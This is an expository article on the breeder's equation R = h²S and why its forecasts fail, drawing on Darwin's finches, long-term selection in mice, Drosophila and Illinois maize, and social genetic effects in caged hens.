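# Predictive failures of the breeder's equation in natural and artificial selection

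## The breeder's equation and what it assumes

The breeder's equation is a formula from quantitative genetics, the branch of genetics that deals with traits that vary by degree, such as height, milk yield or the depth of a beak. It predicts how far the average of a trait in a population will move in one generation when some individuals leave more offspring than others:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, the selection differential S is the difference between the average trait value of the parents and that of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on to their offspring. The response to selection, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The symbol h² stands for the heritability itself, so its value is not squared when using the equation. Stratton notes in *The Evolution of Phenotypes*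 (2008) that the notation comes from Sewall Wright's original derivation, where h stood for a ratio of standard deviations.

Plant and animal breeders developed the breeder's equation to forecast the results of breeding programmes. Geneticists usually credit it to the American animal breeder Jay Lush, who published it in 1937. Evolutionary biologists later applied it to wild populations, where no breeder chooses the parents. Its forecasts are often good over a few generations of controlled breeding. In the wild, heritable traits that seem to be under strong selection often do not change, or change in the direction opposite to the one predicted. On farms, selection for one trait has changed others that breeders were not monitoring. The same arithmetic applies to anything that multiplies by being copied imperfectly and at unequal rates, including AI models that users download, modify and publish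 again.

### Traits, breeding values and fitness

An individual's trait value is z, and the population's average is z̄. The variance, V_P, measures how much individuals differ and is the average of their squared distances from z̄. A covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average, across individuals, of the deviation in one quantity multiplied by the deviation in the other, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together.

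An individual's trait value splits into parts:

z = z̄ + a + e

The breeding value, a, is the part of an individual's deviation from the mean that it transmits, on average, through its genes. The rest of the deviation, e, comes from food, weather, accidents of growth, and the effects of particular combinations of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up in every generation. If V_A is the variance of breeding values, then h² = V_A/V_P.

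Heritability describes differences among individuals, so a trait that genes produce in the same way in everybody, such as having two eyes, has a heritability of about zero. It also applies only to the population and environment in which it is measured. In a standard example, described in the University of Utah's *Quantitative characters III* (2024), the botanists Clausen, Keck and Hiesey grew yarrow at several elevations in California. Height was highly heritable at each site, yet some plants that were relatively tall at one site were relatively short at another.

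Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, so its mean is always 1. In an invented herd, four animals measure 90, 95, 105 and 110 units, with an average of 100, and have 0, 2, 2 and 4 offspring. The parents average 105 when each is counted once per offspring, so S is 5 units. The relative fitnesses are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their covariance with the trait is also 5. S always equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, so either definition can be used.

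### From parents to offspring

Suppose someone plots the trait value of every offspring against the average of its two parents, the midparent value, and fits a straight line with slope b. An offspring whose parents average x then has an expected value of z̄ + b(x − z̄). The derivation in LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* averages this over all the parents that reproduce. Their midparent values average z̄ + S, so their offspring average z̄ + bS, and

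R = bS

What remains is to show that the slope is the heritability. Each parent passes on half of its breeding value, so the expected deviation of an offspring is ½(a₁ + a₂), where 1 and 2 label the parents. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis:

b = Cov[½(a₁ + a₂), ½(z₁ + z₂)] / Var[½(z₁ + z₂)] = ½V_A / ½V_P = h²

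This step assumes that parents pair without regard to the trait, that genes and environment are uncorrelated, and that offspring resemble their parents only through genes. If, for example, large mothers feed their young better, the slope will exceed V_A/V_P.

Suppose h² is 0.4 in the herd of four. Then R = 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, and the next generation should average 102. The other 3 units of the parents' advantage came from food, luck and other things they could not pass on. If selection continued at the same strength for ten generations and heritability stayed the same, the average would rise by 20 units.

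The equation can also be rearranged to calculate the realised heritability by dividing the measured R by the measured S. This value summarises what happened and agrees with the breeder's equation by construction. Testing the equation therefore requires a heritability estimate from another source, such as the resemblance of relatives before selection.

### The finches of Daphne Major

Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues ran such a test on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of 0.34 square kilometres. From 1973 they ringed and measured its finches and followed them from year to year. Almost no rain fell between March 1976 and January 1978. Grant reports in *Systematics and micro-evolution* (1992) that 97 of the 640 ringed medium ground finches (*Geospiza fortis*) alive at the start of the drought survived it.

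The birds ate the small seeds first, and most of what remained was large and hard. Birds with deep beaks could crack these seeds, but many of the others starved. Stratton tabulates survival for a somewhat larger sample of 751 birds. About 5% of birds with beaks less than 9 mm deep survived, compared with 23% of those with beaks between 10 and 11 mm and 30% of those with beaks above 11 mm.

Peter Boag, then a graduate student on the project, had estimated heritabilities by comparing grown offspring with their parents. When the rains returned, the survivors bred, and the team measured the birds that hatched in 1978. Forecasts can be compared with outcomes for beak depth and for a composite measure of overall body size.

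| | Beak depth | Overall body size |
|---|---|---|
| Selection differential, S | 0.53 mm (from 9.31 to 9.84) | about 0.53 standard deviations |
| Heritability, h² | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Predicted response | 0.41 mm | 0.40 standard deviations |
| Observed response | 0.39 mm (to 9.70) | 0.36 standard deviations |

The agreement is very close, probably closer than the data justify. Beak depth and body size are correlated in these birds, so the two columns are hardly independent tests. The heritabilities were estimated from 39 pairs of parents and 82 offspring. The estimates are also flawed because the male at the nest was not always the father. DNA samples showed that another male had sired 44 of 223 young. In Stratton's figures, the slope of offspring on fathers was only 0.22, compared with 0.39 for mothers, and leaving out the wrongly assigned fathers raised the fathers' slope to 0.36. Mothers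 may also affect their young through egg size. Grant and Grant corrected for paternity in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* and put the heritabilities of the birds' traits between 0.5 and 0.9. For beak depth, that range would give forecasts from 0.27 to 0.48 mm. The observed 0.39 mm falls between them, so the direction and approximate size of the forecast are reliable, even if the agreement to the second decimal is luck.

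Later episodes support the same conclusion. Grant and Grant compared predicted with observed responses in ten cases of clear selection on the beak size and shape of medium ground finches and the beak size of cactus finches (*Geospiza scandens*), and found a correlation of 0.83. Grant and Grant (2006) described the strongest response in 33 years of study, which was also close to the prediction from heritability. It came after a larger-beaked competitor had settled on the island and the two species had together depleted the food supply.

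The equation could not forecast the finches' evolution over decades. After the exceptional rains of 1982–83 the food supply changed, and in 1984–85 small birds survived better than large ones, so the next generation was smaller. In the cactus finch, beak shape kept changing through the 1990s with almost no selection on it, because the birds occasionally interbred with medium ground finches. The variance of beak shape more than doubled between 1973 and 2001. The Grants point out that nobody could have predicted in 1973 what either species would look like at the end of the study. The equation forecasts one generation ahead from a given S and does not account for future changes in the weather.

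### Several traits at once

The drought also shows a weakness of analyzing one trait at a time. Survivors' beaks were on average 0.49 standard deviations wider than those of the population they came from. Yet when Trevor Price (not George Price, whose equation appears later) and colleagues separated the effects of each measurement, they found that a wider beak reduced survival among birds of equal beak depth and weight. Wide beaks had become more common because large, deep-beaked birds tended to have them.

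Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, then at the University of Chicago, introduced the method in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983). They regressed relative fitness on all the measured traits together. The slope for each trait, with the others held constant, is its selection gradient, β. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, their lasting contribution was to let field biologists measure selection without knowing anything about a trait's inheritance.

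Inheritance enters through an equation that Lande had published in 1979, the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δz̄ = Gβ, with β = P⁻¹S

Δz̄ is the vector of predicted changes in the trait means, and S is the vector of selection differentials. P is a matrix with the variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere, and G is the corresponding matrix for breeding values. Multiplying S by the inverse of P removes the part of each differential that is due to selection on other measured traits. Multiplying the result by G gives the predicted inherited change in every trait, including correlated responses, which are changes in traits that were not directly selected.

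With only one trait, each table is a single number, and the equation becomes R = V_A × S/V_P, which equals h²S. The herd of four has V_P = 62.5, so β = 5/62.5 = 0.08 per unit and V_A = 0.4 × 62.5 = 25. This gives R = 25 × 0.08 = 2 units, as before.

Two traits are enough to make the answers diverge. Let both have a variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.5, with a covariance of 0.5 between the traits themselves and 0.1 between their breeding values. Suppose the selection differentials are 0.6 for the first trait and 0.2 for the second. Solving for the gradients gives

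β₁ = (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.75 = 0.67
β₂ = (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6)/0.75 = −0.13

and the predicted change in the second trait is

Δz̄₂ = 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.5 × (−0.13) = 0

The one-trait equation would have predicted a rise of 0.1. The second trait is slightly harmful in itself, but its genetic link with the first is just strong enough to cancel the harm.

Genetic covariances can also slow evolution. Grant estimated from beak depth alone that four droughts like the one in 1977 would turn a medium ground finch into a large ground finch. The estimate rose to about 20 when the calculation included several traits and their genetic covariances. The cactus finch differs from the medium ground finch more in its proportions than in its size, and changing one into the other would take about 130 such droughts, or some 13,000 years at one per century.

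All of this works only for measured traits. A regression cannot hold an unmeasured trait constant, so that trait's effect ends up in the gradients of the measured ones. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson (2010), in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, argue that field studies are likely to violate this requirement seriously. This is much less of a problem for a breeder who picks parents on one measurement, since the breeder knows what decided which animals reproduced.

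### Two more general equations

One way round the problem is to stop asking why some individuals have more offspring. The British geneticist Alan Robertson showed in the 1960s that the genetic response equals the covariance of breeding values with relative fitness:

Δz̄ = Cov(a, w)

The secondary theorem of selection predicts that if individuals with high breeding values for size leave more offspring than average, the next generation will inherit larger size. This holds whether size helped them reproduce, a correlated trait helped them, or they were merely lucky. To apply the theorem, a researcher must measure both the trait and the lifetime number of offspring for many individuals of known relatedness, then estimate the genetic covariance between the two. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues point out in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution* (2012) that the resulting prediction gives no insight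 into what form selection took.

George Price, working at University College London, went further. Price (1970) wrote his equation for gene frequencies, but it holds for any trait. Let δ be the difference between the average of an individual's offspring and the individual itself. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wδ)

where E stands for the average over all parents. The covariance is the selection term and equals S. The other part, the transmission term, is the average difference between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its relative fitness. The proof is bookkeeping: the new average is the average of w(z + δ), and subtracting z̄ leaves the two terms.

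In the herd of four, the selection term is 5 units and the average rises by 2, so the transmission term is −3, reflecting the 3 units that the parents could not pass on. For breeding values, an offspring receives on average half of each parent's value, so the transmission term is zero apart from chance, which leaves Robertson's theorem.

Price noted that the equation also covers selection that has nothing to do with genes. His example was a course that some students fail. If IQ affects who passes and does not change during the course, the covariance term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If the course changes IQ, the transmission term is also needed. The equation always holds because it is an identity, but it cannot be used to forecast anything until someone supplies a value for δ. Genetics supplies that value for breeding values, but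 for AI models that people make from other models, someone has to measure it.

Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, used Price's identity to split the exact change into five components. The ordinary equation includes only one of them, the familiar response to selection. Three of the others are kinds of transmission bias, meaning systematic differences between offspring and parents that selection did not produce, and the last is a spurious response. Heywood found that ordinary features of sexual populations, such as inbreeding and interactions between genes, will generally make all five differ from zero. On this account, the quantity that belongs in the equation is the regression of offspring on parents, which V_A/V_P only approximates.

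### When the predictions agree

The breeder's equation and the secondary theorem give the same forecast if the trait is the only cause of its covariance with fitness. To see this, write relative fitness as

w = 1 + β(z − z̄) + ε

where ε is luck that has no connection with either a or e. Then

Cov(a, w) = β Cov(a, z), because ε is unrelated to a
β Cov(a, z) = βV_A, because z = z̄ + a + e and e is unrelated to a
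βV_A = (S/V_P)V_A = h²S, because β = S/V_P

If rich feeding grounds make some animals both larger and more fertile, ε covaries with e, an association biologists call an environmental covariance. The selection differential becomes βV_P + Cov(e, ε), while the covariance of breeding values with fitness is still βV_A. The breeder's equation therefore overestimates the response by h² × Cov(e, ε). In the extreme case, where fertility differences are due entirely to food and not to size, the herd of four would still have S = 5 and the equation would still predict a rise of 2 units, but the genetic change would be zero. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) list environmental covariance among the main obstacles to predicting evolution in natural populations.

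The algebra also implies that if the trait alone causes the differences in fitness associated with it, fitness should rise as steeply with the inherited part of the trait as with the part that is not inherited. If the two slopes clearly differ, h²S is the wrong forecast. Researchers have since run this test on wild sheep and salmon.

A forecast from R = h²S therefore depends on the following assumptions:

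- The trait causes the differences in fitness that go with it. If food, weather or territory raises both, S overstates the selection that can have inherited effects.
- No relevant trait is missing. An unmeasured trait that affects fitness and shares genes with the measured one can speed up the response, cancel it or reverse it.
- Offspring do not differ systematically from their parents for reasons other than selection. Otherwise the average moves even when everyone reproduces equally.
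- Relatives and rivals do not affect the trait. A hen's egg output may depend on the genes of her cage mates as well as her own, and then her own breeding value is only part of what selection changes.
- Variances and environment stay constant. Selection and interbreeding can alter V_A, and a better diet or a run of warm springs can shift the average with no genetic change behind it, or hide a genetic change that did take place.

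## Selection lines of mice, flies and maize

The breeder's equation is most likely to succeed in laboratory selection experiments. The experimenter measures the animals, selects parents on one trait and largely controls how many offspring each contributes. Food and weather are therefore unlikely to raise the trait and fertility together, as they can in the wild. The equation predicts the response over the first several generations fairly well, though it is much more accurate for the average of many lines than for any single small line.

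### How a selection experiment works

The experimenter starts from a base population and estimates its heritability from the resemblance of relatives. In every generation, the experimenter measures the young, breeds from the highest-scoring ones, perhaps the top fifth, and records the selection differential, S. Many experiments include a second line selected in the opposite direction, and most also include a control line with parents picked at random. A change of diet or a bout of disease affects control and selected lines alike, so subtracting the control average from the selected average leaves the genetic change. Replicate lines, started from the same base and treated the same way, show how much of the result is due to chance.

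To find the realised heritability, the experimenter keeps a running total of the selection differentials and plots the total response against it. Suppose the running total is 5, 10 and 15 units after one, two and three generations, and the selected line has moved 2.1, 3.8 and 6.1 units away from the control. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.4, which is the realised heritability. Dividing R by S one generation at a time would give 0.42, 0.34 and 0.46. These values vary because errors in measuring the averages are large compared with one generation's progress.

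The equation passes the test if the slope matches the heritability estimated beforehand and the points stay on a straight line.

### Mice selected for body weight

Douglas Falconer, a geneticist in Edinburgh, selected mice for high and low weight at six weeks of age in the early 1950s. After 11 generations, according to Wilson (1971), the two lines differed by 11 grams, or half the starting weight. The realised heritability was about 0.2 upward and 0.5 downward. A single value of h² implies equal responses in both directions, and Falconer knew of no reason for the responses to differ from the start. One pair of lines was not enough to establish whether the asymmetry was real.

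Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, reported a larger experiment with six replicates, each with a large, a small and a control line. The base stock was a mixture of several laboratory strains that he had kept without selection for 15 generations. Each line had eight breeding pairs per generation. He chose the heaviest or lightest mice within every litter, so the forecast depends on the heritability of differences between littermates. Regressing offspring on parents in the base stock gave an estimate of 0.51 (standard error 0.07) for this heritability.

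The responses, averaged over the six replicates, were nearly linear for ten generations. The realised heritability, estimated from the growing gap between large and small lines, was 0.37 (standard error 0.03). The forecast was therefore more than a third too high, although sampling error alone could explain the difference. Falconer expected some excess because regressions on mothers gave about twice the heritability of regressions on fathers, presumably through the mothers' effect on their young. A second method, which compared the offspring of different fathers, gave a heritability of only 0.09 (standard error 0.08), an estimate far too imprecise for forecasting.

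The separate replicates varied much more than the smooth averages would suggest:

| Replicate | Realised heritability, upward | Realised heritability, downward | From the gap between lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

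Across all six replicates, the difference between the responses to upward and downward selection was not statistically significant. Mice responded better to downward selection in replicate A and to upward selection in replicate D, so an experiment with only one replicate could have led to either conclusion. Falconer attributed most of the variation to random drift, the chance change in gene frequencies that occurs because a few parents pass on only a sample of the population's genes.

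Drift also makes realised heritabilities look more precise than they are. William Hill, another Edinburgh geneticist, had shown that a selection line's chance deviations accumulate from one generation to the next, so they change the slope of the fitted regression instead of scattering the points around it. When Falconer pooled the replicates, the regression had a standard error of 0.014, but the differences between replicates implied a standard error of 0.033.

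A. K. Sheridan's 1988 survey of selection experiments in laboratory and farm animals found that heritabilities estimated in the base population often disagreed with those realised under selection. Some of the disagreement is probably due to drift of the kind Falconer measured, since the usual standard error doesn't account for it. Maternal effects that inflate the estimates would add to the disagreement.

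Some asymmetries, however, are not due to chance. *Two-way within-family and mass selection for 8-week body weight* reports realised heritabilities over 18 generations of 0.29 upward and 0.17 downward in a cross of four inbred mouse strains, but 0.23 and 0.22 in a random-bred stock. The standard errors of 0.01 or 0.02 are probably underestimates, for the reason Hill gave, but the contrast between the stocks suggests that asymmetry depends partly on the genes a stock starts with.

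### Bristles on flies

Long selection experiments need a fast-breeding animal and a trait that is quick to measure. Geneticists often use the number of bristles on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which they can count accurately. Mackay and Lyman (2005) give this trait a heritability of about 0.5 and note that its genetic variation is largely additive, meaning that the effects of different genes mostly add together.

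In the 1950s G. A. Clayton, J. A. Morris and Alan Robertson used fly bristles to test whether heritability estimated at the start of selection could predict the response. Sheldon (1963) reviewed their results and found the predictions usable for at least the first few generations, but thought the poor agreement between replicate lines could equally be a reason to distrust them. After many generations the predictions failed completely. Clayton, Morris and Robertson did not re-estimate heritability while the lines were still responding, so they tested only how long the first estimate stayed useful.

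Clayton and Robertson (1957) argued on theoretical grounds in *An Experimental Check on Quantitative Genetical Theory* that the forecast should break down, because selection changes the gene frequencies on which its variances depend. Many of their lines had slowed considerably by generation 20, though some kept responding until generation 30. The response often stopped abruptly, at what breeders call a plateau or selection limit. Lines on a plateau still had genetic variation.

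Larger populations can achieve a much greater total response. Yoo (1980), in *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila*, selected six lines for more abdominal bristles for 86 to 89 generations, breeding from the top 20% of flies with 50 pairs of parents. The response continued for at least 75 generations. The total response averaged 51 times the response in the first generation, but the pattern of response varied unpredictably between lines. Some reached a plateau, and progress typically sped up again at least once in later generations.

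When Yoo stopped selecting, most lines quickly lost much of their gains. Yoo, Nicholas and Rathie (1980), in *Long-term Selection for a Quantitative Character in Large Replicate Populations of Drosophila*, traced most of the late accelerations to lethal genes. A fly with one copy of such a gene has more bristles, so the experimenter tends to choose it as a parent, but a fly with two copies dies. The gene can therefore become common without spreading to every fly. Once the experimenter stops favouring carriers, the deaths make the gene rarer and the average bristle number falls.

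### A century of selection in maize

The longest such experiment is on maize at the University of Illinois. In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began selecting a variety called Burr's White for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. Each generation, the breeders analyse a sample of ears and plant seed from about the best fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, summarised the results after more than 100 generations.

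Burr's White had about 47 grams of oil and 109 grams of protein per kilogram of kernel. The high-oil line had 224 grams of oil by generation 100, and the high-protein line had 269 grams of protein by generation 99. After 61 generations, the lines were already more extreme than any unselected maize. As of 2005, neither high line had reached a limit. Both low lines had stopped making progress by generation 76, as they neared the point where little oil or protein was left to remove.

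In the high-oil line, realised heritability was a poor guide to the rate of gain. The line gained 2.2 grams per generation in the first nine generations, with a realised heritability of 0.50. Realised heritability was 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, yet the line gained 1.6 grams per generation from generation 59 to 100. Dividing response by heritability shows that S must have grown from roughly 4 grams to roughly 20. The ears had become more variable as their average oil content rose, so the best fifth stood further above the rest. A forecast that kept h² and S at their starting values would have overestimated the gain after 100 generations by only about a quarter, because its h² was much too high and its S much too low, and these errors nearly cancelled.

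The same method fails badly for the low-oil line. Its oil content fell by 2.1 grams per generation at first. At that rate, it would have reached zero after about 22 generations and then become negative.

Breeders at the time also tried to forecast how the maize would respond to selection. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, reviewed 61 generations and found that extending the existing trend had given seriously inaccurate forecasts in at least 9 of 12 cases, and that a formula for selection response did little better.

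The simplest of several explanations Dudley considers for the long response is that very many genes affect oil and protein, and that the useful variants were rare in Burr's White. Selection could then combine variants that had almost never occurred together in one plant. As the response continued, Dudley's estimate of the number of genes separating the high and low lines rose from 54 to 69 for oil, and from 122 to 173 for protein. Because the estimate depends on the progress already made, it is weak evidence for this explanation. Gene mapping, a better check, found more than 50 chromosome regions associated with oil.

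Interactions between genes may also have helped. Crosses between the high-oil and low-oil lines contained less oil than the average of their parents, which would not happen if the genes' effects simply added up. As selection changes the rest of the genome, a variant that once had little effect can gain a larger one and supply new heritable variation. New mutations could also contribute. After the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's response rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per generation and its realised heritability from 0.07 to 0.12, presumably because the extra nitrogen let genetic differences between the plants show in the kernel.

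### How selection reduces variance

Genetic variance begins to fall in the first generation of selection, even in a large population that has lost no genes. Geneticists call this the Bulmer effect, after Michael Bulmer, who described it in 1971. Parents chosen from one end of the distribution have more similar breeding values than parents taken at random, so the averages of their families differ less. Variation within families stays about the same, because each parent still passes on a random half of its genes.

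If many genes each have a small effect, mating among the selected parents is random and the population is large, the variance of breeding values one generation later is

V_A(t+1) = ½V_A(t)[1 − kh²(t)] + ½V_A(0)

The first part is the variation between families, and the second is the variation within them. The factor k measures how much selection reduces the variance of the trait among the parents. When the experimenter breeds from everything above a cut-off in a normal distribution,

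k = i(i − x)

where i is the selection differential and x is the cut-off, both measured in standard deviations from the average. For the top 20%, i = 1.40 and x = 0.84, so k = 0.78.

Take a trait with V_P = 100, V_A = 50 and h² = 0.5. The first generation's response is 0.5 × 1.40 × 10 = 7.0 units. The variance of breeding values then becomes

V_A(1) = ½ × 50 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.5) + ½ × 50 ≈ 40

The environmental variance is still 50, so V_P is now about 90 and h² about 0.45. The second response is 5.9 units. After a few more generations, V_A settles near 37 and the response near 5.6 units per generation. The total over ten generations is about 58 units, whereas multiplying the first response by ten gives 70.

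Most of the lost variance returns within a few generations if selection stops, because reshuffling breaks up the gene combinations that selection favoured. Falconer's mice should have largely escaped this loss because he selected within litters, which uses the half of the variance that does not shrink. This may be one reason his average responses stayed so linear.

### Small populations and lost genes

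Drift removes variance more permanently. In a population with an effective size of N_e, which is roughly the number of parents after allowing for unequal contributions, the expected genetic variance falls by a fraction 1/(2N_e) in every generation:

V_A(t) = V_A(0)[1 − 1/(2N_e)]^t

Falconer's lines had an effective size of 32 and should have lost about 1.6% of their genetic variance to drift per generation, or 15% after ten generations. With an effective size of 10, the loss after ten generations would be 40%.

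In *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) selected lines of flies for 50 generations, using 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents. For a given intensity of selection, larger lines generally made more total progress. When they reduced some lines to fewer parents after generation 16, those lines immediately fell behind the lines they came from. Results varied widely between replicates, especially those with 10 or 20 pairs.

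Selection also uses up variation as favoured gene variants spread to every individual. In *The number of loci affecting a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster*, Gallego and López-Fanjul (1983) selected for fewer bristles for 17 generations and saw both the response and the additive variance decline rapidly. Falconer's large mice seemed to be approaching a similar limit, with all six lines close to 34 grams by the end. Falconer inferred that a few genes with large effects were responsible. If many minor genes had been involved, lines with so few mice would have lost different ones and stopped at different weights.

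### When natural selection pulls the other way

Some of the parents an experimenter selects may fail to breed. By the end of Falconer's 23 generations, his small lines weaned 4.4 young per mating, compared with 7.4 in the controls. In four of the six small lines, the pairs that failed to breed were lighter than the others, so natural selection was opposing his selection for small size. In three lines this reduced S to between 75% and 84% of what it would have been if every pair had bred.

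The small lines stopped making much progress because S had dropped to about a third of its starting value. Their realised heritability had not fallen by the end of the experiment. A forecast from the original S would have failed even with the correct heritability. Yoo likewise found natural selection strong enough to reduce bristle number in lines that had been selected upward for 58 or 69 generations.

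Asymmetry should be more consistent in traits that are part of reproduction. Natural selection has already made many of the variants that raise fertility common, so fertility has more room to fall than to rise. Inbreeding also lowers fertility in both lines, which adds to the downward response and subtracts from the upward one unless the control is equally inbred. Richard Frankham reviewed such experiments in 1990 and found that the response was usually greater in the direction of lower fitness.

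Opposing natural selection does not explain every plateau. Careau and colleagues (2013) analysed 31 generations of mice selected for running on a wheel. Four selected lines reached limits at different times and at different levels of running. Neither litter sizes nor the selection differentials achieved showed evidence that natural selection had caused these limits.

### Skewed breeding values

The breeder's equation also assumes that an animal's expected breeding value rises along a straight line with its trait value. This holds if breeding values and environmental deviations are both normally distributed. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, shows that for other distributions R/S generally depends on which animals the breeder selects. This can happen even when the trait's distribution looks fairly normal, for example after a cross between two breeds.

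A skewed distribution of breeding values can make the response strongly asymmetric in the first generation, without drift, inbreeding or natural selection. Suppose 90% of the animals in a hypothetical population have a breeding value of −1 and 10% have +9, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 9. If the environmental deviations are normal and also have a variance of 9, h² is 0.5. Breeding from the top 14% gives an R/S of 0.73, since most of the selected animals have the high breeding value. Breeding from the bottom 14% gives only 0.18, since nearly all of those animals have the same breeding value and differ only in their environmental deviations.

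Selection produces some skew, so even a population that starts out normally distributed will not stay exactly normal. The departure is usually minor when many genes of small effect are involved, but it becomes serious when one gene has a large effect, as the late accelerations in Yoo's flies suggest.

### How long a forecast lasts

Strictly, the breeder's equation predicts the response for only one generation, because the variances are different in the next. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, considers heritability in the base population enough to predict the response for a few generations but essentially useless for long-term prediction. Falconer's averages, with 48 breeding pairs in each direction of selection, stayed close to the forecast for ten generations. About five to ten generations is a reasonable limit for a well-measured trait in a population of that size,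 with some allowance for the Bulmer effect when selection acts across the whole population.

A single line with eight pairs is less reliable, since drift can hide or double its response over the same period. By the last generation of Yoo's experiment, multiplying the initial response per generation by the number of generations would have overestimated the total response by about 70%, even for the average of six fairly large lines.

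The breeder's equation can stay useful for longer if its inputs are measured again. In generation 65 of the Illinois experiment, Dudley and a colleague re-estimated the genetic variance in all four lines. The gain they predicted for one more generation was close to the average gain per generation until then.

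## Laying hens that lower each other's egg output

The breeder's equation assumes that an animal's trait does not depend on the genes of the animals around it. This holds for bristle number in flies but not for egg laying in a shared cage. Hens compete for food and peck at each other's feathers, and the pecking sometimes turns into cannibalism. In the extreme case, according to the textbook chapter *Associative Effects*, an aggressive hen may kill all her cage-mates.

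A hen's egg record depends partly on the birds she lives with. If she takes food from them, her record rises and theirs fall, and a breeder who compares the records will overrate her genes for laying. Her daughters may inherit her aggression, and on a farm they will share cages with the daughters of other hens chosen the same way. The new generation may then lay fewer eggs than the last, even though the breeder picked the hens with the best records. Geneticists call the effect of one individual's genes on another's trait an indirect genetic effect, or sometimes a social or associative effect.

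### Selecting whole families

One remedy is to select hens by the performance of their whole cage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, reported an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed the daughters of each cock together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how long the hens survived and how many eggs they laid. An unselected control line lived in one-bird cages.

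| Selected line, over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per day from 100 living hens | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed at the start | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the laying rate of living hens rose by less than a third. By generation 6, mortality among selected hens in shared cages was no higher than among control hens in individual cages (9.1%). Most of the improvement in survival had come by generation 3.

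These figures alone do not establish a genetic change. Cannibalism is very sensitive to light, crowding and climate, and the control hens were in single cages, so they could not be used to tell whether conditions in the shared cages had improved over the years. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, describe a later trial in which survival differed by 20% between two locations for hens of the same generation. A difference that large would explain some of Muir's result, but not all of it.

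In a companion paper with the same main title, Craig and Muir (1996) made a fairer comparison in generation 7. They tested the selected line, the control line and a commercial strain in both single cages and cages of 12. All the birds had intact beaks, and each cage held only one stock. According to Ellen and colleagues' summary, the selected hens in the shared cages had significantly better plumage than either of the other stocks and about the same body weight. Housing and beak trimming were the same for all three stocks, so they cannot explain this difference. The selected line also descended from the control line, so the two must have diverged after the experiment began. Drift could have contributed, since there was only one selected line, but it is unlikely to have produced so large a change in the direction Muir was selecting for.

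The hen experiment is good evidence that group selection works, but its comparison with the commercial strain is only suggestive evidence that individual selection backfires. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection from the same base population made the hens' survival worse. Yet Craig and Muir list the commercial strain separately from the control and the line derived from the control. A commercial strain has different ancestors and a long separate breeding history, and either could explain why its hens did badly together.

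Flour beetles provide a more direct comparison. They often eat eggs and pupae of their own species, so a beetle can do well while its group shrinks. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected randomly formed groups for large or small population size. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Ellen and colleagues report that when Wade used individual selection to increase population size, it fell in the next generation.

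### How the response gets the wrong sign

The geneticist Bruce Griffing published a model of such cases in 1967. Muir and Piter Bijma, of Wageningen University, later developed it into a practical method, and Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, in *Multilevel selection 1*, set out the theory. In a cage of n hens, the trait value of hen i is

z_i = z̄ + d_i + Σs_j + e_i

Here d_i is the hen's direct breeding value, the inherited effect she has on her own trait. Each of her n − 1 cage-mates, indexed by j, adds an indirect breeding value, s_j. The remainder, e_i, covers all non-inherited effects. Both kinds of breeding value are deviations from the population average.

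A hen's own s is missing from her record because it acts only on the others. Her genes' full contribution to the population's average is her total breeding value:

t_i = d_i + (n − 1)s_i

Robertson's secondary theorem still holds if t replaces the ordinary breeding value, so R = Cov(t, w). When the breeder selects on individual records, relative fitness rises with z at a slope of S/V_P, and

R = (S/V_P) × Cov(t_i, z_i)

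If the cage-mates are unrelated, their s values have no connection with t_i. The only part of hen i's record that covaries with her total breeding value is then d_i:

Cov(t_i, z_i) = Cov[d_i + (n − 1)s_i, d_i] = V_D + (n − 1)C

R = S × [V_D + (n − 1)C]/V_P

V_D is the variance of direct breeding values, and C is the covariance between a hen's direct and indirect breeding values. C is negative if hens with genes for laying more eggs also tend to reduce their cagemates' laying more. A breeder who estimates heritability from relatives in different cages will get V_D/V_P and predict a response of S × V_D/V_P. When S is positive, this prediction is always positive, but the true response is negative if C is below −V_D/(n − 1).

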